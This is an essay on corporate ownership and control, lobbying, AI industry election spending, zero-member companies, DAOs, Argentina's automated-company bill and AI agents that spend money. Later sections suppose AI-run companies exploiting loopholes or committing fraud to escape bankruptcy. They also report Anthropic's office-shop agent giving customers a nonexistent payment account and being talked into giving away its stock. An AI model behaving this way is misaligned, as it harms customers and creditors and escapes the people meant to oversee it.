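Shareholders in the companies Berle and Means studied lost control because there were so many of them. Today, founders who sell shares to the public often write the separation of ownership from control into the company's charter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

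A clear example is the AI company Anthropic, which filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on most matters | No |
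| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |

Someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic could not take over the company, because the trust picks most of the directors and the founders' share outvotes the public on almost everything else. According to the filing, Class A shareholders will generally have no effect on the outcome "regardless of how they vote". If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share lapses once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic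 once enough founders have left.

The seven founders need little of the company's stock to keep 50.1% of the vote. By Lichtenberg's figures, each holds about 240 million Class A shares, and 847 million shares are about 5% of the company, so together they own roughly 10%. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same share of the vote.

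This resembles the Danish foundations' control of companies with outside shareholders, though Anthropic's trust has no claim on the profits. The arrangement is meant to let Anthropic put its stated public benefit, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term good, ahead of profit when the two conflict. Delaware law requires its directors to balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests. Investors who dislike the arrangement can refuse to buy shares, so Anthropic will not be betraying them if it gives up profits for safety. But shareholders have almost no remedy if the founders and trustees use their freedom badly.

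Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. Single-class technology companies trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control helps shareholders, because the founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on keeping control.

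### Larger companies, unequally owned

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) collected a century of data on the size of American businesses for *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*. The largest 0.1% of corporations held 47% of all corporate assets in the 1930s and hold 88% now, according to Chicago Booth's *Recessions May Be Surprisingly Good for Your Health*. The share of sales held by the top 1% of corporations rose 20 percentage points between 1959 and 2018, the American Economic Association reports. Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterward.

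The top 0.1% of corporations in the United States has grown from around 500 companies in the early 1930s to more than 6,000 now, because the total number of corporations has risen from about half a million to more than six million. Many of these are tiny, so some of the increase in the top group's share comes from the spread of very small corporations, although Kwon and colleagues find that concentration also rose on other measures. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and technology, and output grew faster in those industries. This suggests that being large became more efficient, so the rise in concentration is not necessarily a sign of monopoly.

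Most of the claims on a company's wealth still belong, directly or indirectly, to people. Its shares may belong to another company, a fund or a pension scheme, but most of these chains of ownership end with a household. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated that in 2019 foreigners owned about 40% of American corporate stock, American retirement accounts about 30% and American investors' taxable accounts about 25%. Most of the rest belonged to non-profits and similar bodies, which have no owners.

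Federal Reserve figures show that the richest 1% of American households own about half of the shares and mutual funds that households hold outside pension schemes. The richest 10% own nearly nine tenths, and the bottom half own about 1%. Pensions spread the gains more widely, but many households have no pension invested in shares.

### What lobbying buys

Companies spend much more on lobbying than on elections. The research group OpenSecrets counted about $4.4 billion of federal lobbying in 2024. Lee Drutman's *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015) found that business accounted for more than three quarters of federal lobbying spending, and that companies and their associations spent $34 for every dollar spent by unions and public-interest groups.

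The side with more money does not always win. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) picked 98 issues at random from those that lobbyists were working on, interviewed people on all sides and followed each issue for four years. A side's resources were only weakly related to whether it won, partly because rich companies and trade groups often opposed one another. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues, which suits whoever benefits from the existing rules. Companies that have lobbied for decades have often helped write those rules.

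Lobbying can be very profitable when a group of companies wants the same thing and few people are paying attention. In 2004 Congress let American companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) found that the companies that lobbied for this spent $283 million and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or about $220 for every dollar spent. This overstates the return, because Congress might have passed some version of the law anyway, but even a small fraction of it would make lobbying an excellent investment.

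### Whose preferences become law

The most famous study of political influence in America is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. They estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, and recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

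The preferences of median citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. When Gilens and Page included all three in one statistical model, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for median citizens, which is indistinguishable from zero. The government adopted about 18% of proposals that one in five affluent people supported and 45% of those that four in five supported. Business groups had a larger effect than unions and other mass-membership groups, and the positions of business groups were slightly negatively correlated with what average citizens wanted.

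Several political scientists dispute the result for ordinary citizens. The preferences of median and affluent citizens were so similar that their effects are hard to separate statistically. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that the method could badly underestimate the median citizen's influence. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

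These criticisms make it hard to say that ordinary Americans have no influence. They weaken the finding about business groups much less, because those groups' positions were not closely correlated with those of either income group. But the whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so a proposal's fate depended mostly on other things.

### Why companies spend so little on elections

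In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder examined why companies don't spend far more on elections if policy is worth billions to them. They found that most campaign money came from individuals in fairly small amounts, and that companies' political committees usually gave a candidate much less than the legal limit. They also reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions affected legislators' votes. In three quarters of the cases, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to make legislators vote against the donor. They concluded that people give to campaigns mostly because they enjoy taking part, much as they give to charity, and that companies give small amounts because they get little in return.

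There are two good objections. One is that money may buy attention before there is anything to vote on. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for a meeting and randomly varied whether the offices were told that the people attending were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told. The other objection is that a threat can work without the company spending anything. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan point out that a legislator may obey a company to stop it from funding an opponent. The threats that work best would then be missing from contribution records, because the company never has to spend the money.

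*Citizens United* offered a better test because the 2010 decision ended bans on corporate spending on state elections in about half the states and changed little in the others. Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams (2016) compared the two groups and found that Republicans' chance of winning a seat in a state's lower house rose by about four percentage points where a ban had ended. Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner (2014) had studied changes in state law from 1968 to 2009 and found that such bans made little difference to either party. The results may differ because the earlier period came before super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

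Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines (2021) used the same comparison to study laws instead of elections. After 2010, the states that had lost their bans adopted more business-friendly policies than they otherwise would have. Policies that hardly affected companies did not shift in this way. This is the strongest evidence that corporate election money changes policy, because the Supreme Court imposed the change on these states at a time they did not choose.

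### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). One of the two main networks, Leading the Future, favours light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in February that it would give $20 million to a related non-profit (WYSU, 2026), but it barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Meta and Google funded super PACs for state races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could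 reshape Congress* (2026).

These sums are small for the donors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, so its gift was about 0.015% of that. The largest donations to Leading the Future came from individuals, so a law like Montana's I-194, which limits only spending by companies and other artificial persons, would not have stopped them.

The largest fight was over the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future therefore saw an opponent lose without gaining an obvious ally.

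The networks then became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and linked this to public anger over data centres and jobs. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The most the industry spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline".

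The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI groups copied, had similar trouble. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that candidates backed by Fairshake, the industry's main network, won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. The industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election and $28.3 million on the winning side.

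Such tallies are weak evidence of what the money did. Super PACs back safe candidates partly to improve their own records, so a high success rate does not prove influence. The losses are hard to interpret too, because most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won Senate seats in Ohio, Texas, Iowa and Kansas. Many advertisements were not meant to change minds about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in the Illinois primaries, AI and crypto groups mostly ran advertisements about opposing President Trump and only occasionally referred to their industries.

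White argues that Fairshake's power in Congress came largely from legislators' fear of it, as the iceberg theory would predict, and that Brown's victory has weakened it. That fear would stop legislators from introducing some bills, and bills that are never introduced are hard to count. Companies and executives are also buying goodwill more quietly. Citation Needed's tracker lists direct contributions of about $109,000 to Mike Johnson and $104,000 to Hakeem Jeffries, the two parties' leaders in the House, who both had safe seats.

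### Against the shareholders

Managers of large companies sometimes act against their shareholders' interests, and the most expensive cases involve bad investments more than high pay. The chief executives of the S&P 500 together earn very roughly $10 billion a year, under 1% of their companies' profits. By contrast, Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz (2005) found that shareholders of American companies lost $240 billion when their companies announced acquisitions between 1998 and 2001. A few huge deals caused most of the loss.

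Political spending could be another way for managers to pursue their own interests, but the evidence conflicts. Rajesh Aggarwal, Felix Meschke and Tracy Wang (2012) found that companies that donated more to politics had lower returns afterwards, and concluded that the donations served managers. Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Alexei Ovtchinnikov (2010) found higher returns at companies that supported more candidates. In both studies, some other feature of the companies could explain the pattern.

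These losses are limited. Takeovers, share-based pay and the need to raise new money still push managers to increase the share price, and shareholders as a group have done very well over the past century. Shareholders have little control over particular decisions, but most want the company to make money, and companies generally do.

### For the shareholders, against other people

Companies do more damage when managers serve shareholders well and the harm falls on other people. For decades DuPont released a toxic chemical used in making Teflon from a factory in West Virginia. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales (2017) used internal documents from later lawsuits to reconstruct the company's 1984 decision to continue. They concluded that polluting was a reasonable choice for DuPont's shareholders at the time, even though preventing the pollution would have cost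 less than the harm to people's health. Better control by shareholders would therefore not have protected people living near the factory.

The 2004 tax holiday followed the same pattern. Congress intended the returning profits to create jobs and barred companies from using them to buy back shares. Dhammika Dharmapala, Fritz Foley and Kristin Forbes (2011) found no increase in domestic investment or employment. For each extra dollar companies brought home, they paid shareholders another 60 to 92 cents.

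Index funds could add to the problem, since a saver who owns every airline gains nothing when one takes customers from another. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) estimated that such common ownership raised American air fares by 3–7%. Other economists have reanalysed the data and found no reliable effect, so the harm is possible but not established.

When companies gain at the public's expense, their shareholders also lose as taxpayers, customers and neighbours. Someone with enough shares may still come out ahead, but most people do not have enough. Suppose a new law lets companies raise prices by $1 billion a year and keep all of it as profit. The poorer half of American households account for about 30% of the country's consumer spending, so they would pay around $300 million. With 1% of the shares, they would get back at most $10 million.

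## Company forms for software, from the zero-member company to Argentina's bill

Most corporate profits eventually reach a household, but they might not if software controlled a company that no human owned. No country treats a program as a legal person, so a program cannot own property. A company can, and it can bind itself to follow a program's decisions. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that existing law allowed this. Several governments have since written company laws with software in mind, and Argentina's bill of 2026 is the most ambitious.

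### A company without members

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American form of business. It protects its owners, called *members*, from its debts, as a corporation does, but lets them write most of their own rules in a contract called the operating agreement. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern explained how someone could use this freedom to put a program in charge.

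Suppose Clara has written a program that rents server space, sells translations online and pays its own bills. She would take four steps:

1. Form an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. Sign an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the program decides, within the law.
3. Transfer the program and its money to the company.
4. Resign as a member.

This leaves a *zero-member company*, which owns the program that directs it. The company can make contracts and sue, but it has no residual claimant, meaning nobody is entitled to its profits.

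Bayern relied on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that about twenty states have adopted with variations. It lets the operating agreement govern the company's activities, and it lets a member resign. It also dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days in a row, but this rule is not on the act's list of provisions that an operating agreement cannot change. Bayern concluded that Clara's agreement could switch the rule off.

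Some states make it harder to keep an LLC without members. In Delaware, for example, an LLC that loses its last member dissolves unless a new one joins within a set period. Bayern described another method for these states, in which Clara forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then resigns from both. Each company always has at least one member, but once Clara resigns, neither has a human member.

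Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), argued that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not let software use them to gain a legal status that no legislature had meant to give it. The wording offers some support for this. The model act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear whose agreement it is once the last member leaves. The 90-day rule also looks like a grace period for events such as the death of a sole owner. Bayern can reply that American courts usually enforce these agreements as written.

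Scherer is probably right about how a judge would treat the simple version. The two-company version is harder to reject, because each company has a member that the law already recognises as a person. No court has ruled on either version in a reported decision. A case may take a long time to arise, because a zero-member company has no members to sue it, creditors have no reason to complain while it pays them, and a state official would first have to notice that it existed.

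### LoPucki's warning

The law professor Lynn LoPucki took Bayern's argument as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies controlled solely by a program would do best in crime and terrorism, because their largest advantage over human competitors is that punishment does not deter them. A company would also give the program a legal identity, which would let it trade without anyone knowing it was a program.

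LoPucki thought governments would find this almost impossible to stop. Most company forms in most countries let a program have complete control, even without Bayern's trick. Companies can move their registration to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for them, as New Jersey and Delaware did. American states also don't know who controls the companies they create.

The last point has held up well. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their *beneficial owners*, the humans who ultimately own or control them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. LoPucki's prediction about crime is less certain. Human criminals can already hide behind shell companies, and a program has to get past a bank's identity checks to open an account, although it doesn't need an account if it uses only cryptocurrency.

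### How a program holds money

A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on thousands of computers. Ethereum and similar blockchains can store programs, called *smart contracts*, as well as account balances. An ordinary account has a private key, a secret number that its owner uses to authorise payments. A smart contract has an address and a balance but no key. The network's computers pay out its funds only when somebody triggers the program and its conditions are met.

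A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, uses such programs to run its affairs. Suppose 1,000 people each send $500 to a smart contract and receive 500 voting tokens. One of them proposes to pay a developer $20,000. The program counts votes for a week, and if enough token holders approve, anyone can trigger the payment, and there is no treasurer who could refuse to make it. If the vote fails, even the programmer who wrote the contract cannot send the money, unless the contract grants them special powers, as many do.

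In 2016 an early example, The DAO, raised about $150 million. Within weeks an attacker used a flaw in the program to withdraw roughly a third of the money. Ethereum's developers and most of the people who ran its computers then agreed to rewrite the ledger to return the money. Two years later they declined to do the same for people whose funds another bug had frozen. Humans could therefore take capital back from a program that gave them no way to do so, but only if most of the people running a worldwide network agreed.

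### Partners by accident

The code that protects a DAO's funds does not protect its members from liability. Under American law, people who run a business together for profit are partners, whether or not they meant to form a partnership, and each is liable for all of the business's debts.

*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) applied this rule to a DAO that ran a cryptocurrency lending and trading service. In November 2021 a hacker tricked one of its developers into revealing private keys and stole about $55 million. Users who had lost about $1.7 million sued for negligence, arguing that everyone who held the DAO's voting tokens was a partner. A federal judge in California found the argument plausible because token holders could vote on how to run the business and spend its funds, and might share in its profits. The judge let the case proceed against the founders and two investment firms that held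 tokens.

This ruling was preliminary, so the judge had to assume that the users' account of the facts was true. But in 2024 another federal judge in California reasoned similarly in a case against Lido DAO and allowed claims against three venture capital firms to proceed. On this theory, someone with $100 of tokens could owe the whole $1.7 million and would then have to seek contributions from thousands of anonymous partners.

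A DAO without a legal form therefore reverses the usual priorities of company law. Its creditors may be unable to reach the funds inside the program, which amounts to very strong entity shielding, but they can pursue any member they can find, so the members have no owner shielding.

### Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

Wyoming fixed the second problem in 2021 by letting a DAO register as a kind of LLC, which gives its members limited liability. The original act allowed an "algorithmically managed" DAO. The current version leaves management to the members, or to the members together with their smart contracts. Either way, somebody must be able to change the contracts, and the law dissolves a DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. In 2024 Wyoming added a form for non-profit DAOs with at least 100 members.

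The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, passed a similar law in 2022. It lets DAOs from anywhere register as LLCs and requires them to identify their largest holders.

Both laws give legal standing to a group of token holders rather than to the software, and allow the group to make decisions by program. The holders might use AI agents to vote for them, but the statutes are written for organisations with members who can change the rules, a safeguard that Bayern's zero-member company lacks.

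### What Argentina's bill says

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's 1972 company law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Most of the bill concerns ordinary businesses. It gives shareholders more freedom to write their own rules and forbids public registries from adding requirements. Nine of its 277 articles cover companies run by software.

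One of the nine creates the *automated company*. Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), the government's text, defines this as a company of any type that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. The company must declare this in its bylaws and include the word *Automatizada* in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its systems cause. The article contains nothing else, so an automated company otherwise follows the rules for its type.

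The other eight articles create a company form for DAOs, which may be wholly or partly autonomous. The main requirements are as follows.

- **Legal representative.** At least one human being must represent the DAO and bind it in "all acts that require human intervention". The bill does not list those acts.
- **Promoter.** The promoter, who signs the founding document and sets up the DAO, has unlimited liability for the debts of forming and registering it. Once it is registered, the DAO takes over these debts and the promoter is free of them.
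- **Members.** The software must allow only people or bodies with a verified identity to hold tokens, and must keep each token linked to its holder. The DAO must also be able to identify its beneficial owners for the authorities.
- **Inspection.** Regulators can demand information, but they need a court order to examine parts of the software that are protected as trade secrets or intellectual property.

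The legal representative is personally liable only for harm from deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or a breach of the law, the bylaws or instructions. If the software harms a customer and the representative has done none of these things, the customer can claim only against the DAO.

### What the government advertised

Milei promoted the plan in the *Financial Times* as a new legal category, the *non-human corporation*. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes an entity run by AI agents or robots that can hold assets and sign contracts, and that need not have human shareholders. The plan was part of a pitch to technology investors that also included promises of no AI regulation and a low corporate tax rate.

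Argentina's bill is more conventional, since its first article says that a company exists when "one or more persons" agree to contribute to a business and share its profits and losses. A person here can be another company, so a company needs no direct human shareholders, but a human still owns it indirectly, perhaps through several companies. An AI agent cannot be a shareholder, because nothing in the bill makes it a person.

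The DAO form leaves more room for argument. The general rules apply to DAOs only where they are compatible with the form, the promoter need not be a member, and the specific grounds for dissolving a DAO do not include the loss of all its members. A lawyer could try to use these gaps to create a zero-member company, much as Bayern did with the American model act, but a judge would have to ignore the definition of a company to accept it.

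The Next Web was right that the government's publicity had played down the role of humans, but its own summary overstates their liability by saying a human is "on the hook for its debts". The promoter is liable for the cost of setting up the company but not for what the company does afterwards, and for most of a DAO's life no human has unlimited liability for its debts.

The three questions have the following answers for the forms described so far.

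| Form | Who directs the capital | Who receives its gains | Who can take it away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-member company | The program | Nobody; the company keeps them | The company's creditors; the state |
| DAO without a legal form | Token holders, within the program's rules | Token holders | Hackers; most of the network acting together |
| Argentine automated company | AI agents, under the company's directors | Shareholders | Its creditors; its shareholders; the courts |
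| Argentine DAO | The software and the token holders | Token holders | Its creditors; the registry; the courts |

### The bill in the Senate

Deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger, who was behind the bill, defended it before the Senate's general legislation committee on 24 June. He said there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, according to *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026). The senate of Corrientes province had a different concern and passed *Resolución Nº 14* (Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes), which asks for respect for provincial powers and mostly cites articles about the public registries.

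The bill then stalled until the government's senators revived it in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). On 20 August, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported a retreat. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, said automated companies would need somebody responsible for them, and their governing body would include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems.

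El Día concluded that the amendment rules out a company with no human participation. That depends on the final wording, because a legal person can be another company, and the amendment would achieve little if one automated company could supervise another. A rival bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs but includes human responsibility in its title.

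Argentina's proposal was still a bill in late September. Experts told the news agency EFE that it would make the country a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

### Nobody to imprison

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the *Financial Times* on 8 June. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* describes the article at length. Milei replied ten days later in an official statement, the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026).

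Harari's main objection is that AI agents would be good at finding legal loopholes and hard to deter from breaking the law. Human chief executives care more about staying out of prison than about their companies, but an AI chief executive has no body to lock up. Milei replied that humans also cheat, that nobody proposed to abolish companies after the energy trader Enron collapsed, and that autonomous firms would face the same penalties as any others.

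Harari's argument is stronger than Milei's here. Enron is a poor example for Milei because its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, went to prison for about twelve years, and the penalties cannot be the same for a company with nobody to imprison. A court could still jail a person who deliberately set up an automated company to commit fraud. The difficult case is an agent that breaks the law without any human's instruction or knowledge. A court could fine the company or order somebody to shut the agent down, but nobody knows how well such threats would deter an AI agent.

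### Bankruptcy as a threat

Harari also suggested that an AI chief executive would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, because bankruptcy would amount to death for a purely corporate being. Milei saw a contradiction in this, arguing that if AI agents fear bankruptcy that much, they have more to lose than human executives and should be more careful to obey the law.

Milei is right about healthy companies and Harari about failing ones. Suppose a fraud would bring in $2 million, with an even chance that the authorities discover it and confiscate everything the company has. A company with $50 million and no debts would be foolish to try it. A company with $1 million that must repay $1.5 million next week will fail if it stays honest, but has an even chance of surviving if it cheats. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Human managers do it too, but the risk of prison gives them a reason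 to let the company fail.

Both assume that the agent's fate depends on the company's, but the same AI model could run thousands of companies and carry on after one closed. Whether an agent would try to avoid bankruptcy depends on its training and instructions.

### Assets that victims can claim

Milei's best argument is that a company has assets to seize. He wrote that if AI agents are riskier than human managers, it becomes more important to know which assets back their activities. He would rather have a claim on some assets than "no protection at all".

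This is persuasive if the alternative is an anonymous program with a cryptocurrency wallet, but the alternative may be a person who owns the program and is liable for what it does. Suppose Clara runs a fleet of AI-controlled delivery drones that cause $2 million of damage. If she owns the drones herself, the victims can pursue all her assets. If an automated company with $20,000 owns them, the victims get a penny for every dollar they lost, and Clara keeps her personal assets.

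The bill's articles on automated companies and DAOs require neither minimum capital nor insurance. El Día's *Reforma en la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) notes that the reform would also loosen the existing rules on company capital. A court could hold the people behind a company liable if they used it to break the law or defeat other people's rights, even without proof of intent, but under the bill courts are to use this power sparingly. Milei's argument amounts to a case for companies that can pay for the harm they cause, and the bill doesn't ensure that companies will have the money to do so.

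Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. The bill is consistent with that view, since the legal person it creates is the company. Clara's protection comes from ordinary limited liability, which would apply equally to a company with bicycles instead of drones.

### Many small companies or a few large ones

Harari warned that legal personality would give AI agents access to finance and politics, perhaps including campaign donations. Milei argued that AI makes it easier to start a business, so he expected firms to become smaller and more numerous. He was also more worried about states, which alone have a monopoly on power, than about companies, which have to compete.

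In economic theory, AI could make companies either smaller or larger. It could make it cheaper to buy services from outside, which favours small firms, but it could also make it cheaper to manage a huge organisation, which favours large ones. The American evidence is discouraging for Milei, because concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in technology. A large number of companies would not prove that ownership was dispersed, because the bill lets a single-member company own another single-member company, so one investor could have thousands.

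Harari's point about donations applies to companies of any size. Argentina has let companies donate to election campaigns, within limits, since 2019. Automated companies could presumably donate too, unless the bill or another law made an exception.

### The Dutch precedent

Milei cited the Dutch East India Company as an innovation that had made Amsterdam rich. Harari replied that people felt its consequences most in Jayakarta, which the company burned down, and that Milei risked turning Buenos Aires into a new Batavia. Milei called the comparison inaccurate because, in his view, the Dutch state "caused and allowed the abuse" by giving the company sovereign powers. An automated company would have no such powers, and the law could dissolve it.

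Milei is right about the charter, and the difference is important because no automated company would have the legal right to raise an army. But he chose the example, and the company's profits in Amsterdam depended on the same powers as its conquests in Asia. Blaming the state for everything is also too simple, since Coen, the company's governor-general, often acted before even its directors knew.

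Milei found the state's power to dissolve a company most reassuring, and the precedent is most useful on that point. The Dutch state had that power too, but it kept renewing the charter because the company was useful. Argentina wants automated companies because it hopes they will bring investment and tax revenue. If they do, a future government will have the same reason not to dissolve them.

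## AI agents that already hold, earn and spend money

Argentina's automated companies are only a proposal, but AI agents already handle money through accounts that people and companies have opened for them. An agent's independence depends mostly on who could take the money back. Users can cut off agents that shop for them, as companies can with agents that run their shops. A few agents also have cryptocurrency that strangers meant for the agents themselves, although in the best-known case one man controls the money.

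### Agents that shop for their users

Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Many of them may never have let it spend money.

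Card payments do not suit an agent that makes thousands of tiny purchases a day, because processors typically charge 30 cents plus a percentage on each one, as Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy*. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched an alternative called x402. It revives "402 Payment Required", a response code that the designers of the web's HTTP standard reserved in 1997 for future use.

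Suppose Clara's agent is buying a weather forecast that costs 2 cents. It requests the forecast from the seller's server, which returns code 402, a price, an address and the currencies it accepts. The agent's wallet signs a payment in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. The blockchain records the transfer, and the server sends the forecast. Clara has no account with the seller and does not approve the purchase.

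The research firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments by AI agents by September 2026 on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) puts the total across all blockchains at over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million. The largest category of purchases was answers from other AI models, followed by data and search services. On Base, 87% of the payments were for 10 cents or less.

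A small share of the payments seems to account for most of the money. A separate study, described in EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026), counted 136.7 million payments on Base worth $44.1 million, or 32 cents on average. If 87% of them were for at most 10 cents, those small payments would total no more than $12 million. The other 13% would account for at least $32 million, nearly three quarters of the total.

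Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, takes faster spending and repeat funding as a sign that developers are making automated commerce part of everyday work. That may be true of a small group. ASPERN, a site that tracks agents on blockchains, reports in *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* that 446 addresses account for 87% of the agent payments it has recorded. Of the 39,843 addresses that ever paid, about half did so only once, and ASPERN can match only 584 to a named agent, so some of this traffic may come from ordinary scripts.

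A cardholder can dispute a charge, but a blockchain transfer is normally final. According to the study in EconoTimes, payment totals also offer little evidence that sellers delivered anything. Most safeguards therefore limit in advance how much an owner can lose. Amazon's cloud business lets customers set budgets and time limits for their agents' payments. On the TON blockchain, an owner can fund a separate wallet and give the agent its own key to it. According to TON Docs, the agent then has complete control of that wallet but no access to the owner's main one, and the owner can revoke the key. The agent could still spend the whole balance before the owner noticed.

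### Anthropic's office shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, put a Claude model in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling the model, acted as its wholesaler.

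The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and warned that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model managed the shop poorly, and the business lost value over time. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model only said it would keep the request in mind. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

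Newer models did better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was to make the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but this agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so they had the same weaknesses.

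People still prevented the worst mistakes. The shopkeeper had no direct access to payments, so a human checked every purchase. One employee stopped the agents from signing a contract that would have broken a 1958 American ban on trading onion futures, and another pointed out that the shopkeeper's offer of $10 an hour for a security guard was below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* use a machine, they talked it into giving away its entire stock.

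### Bigger businesses, mostly at a loss

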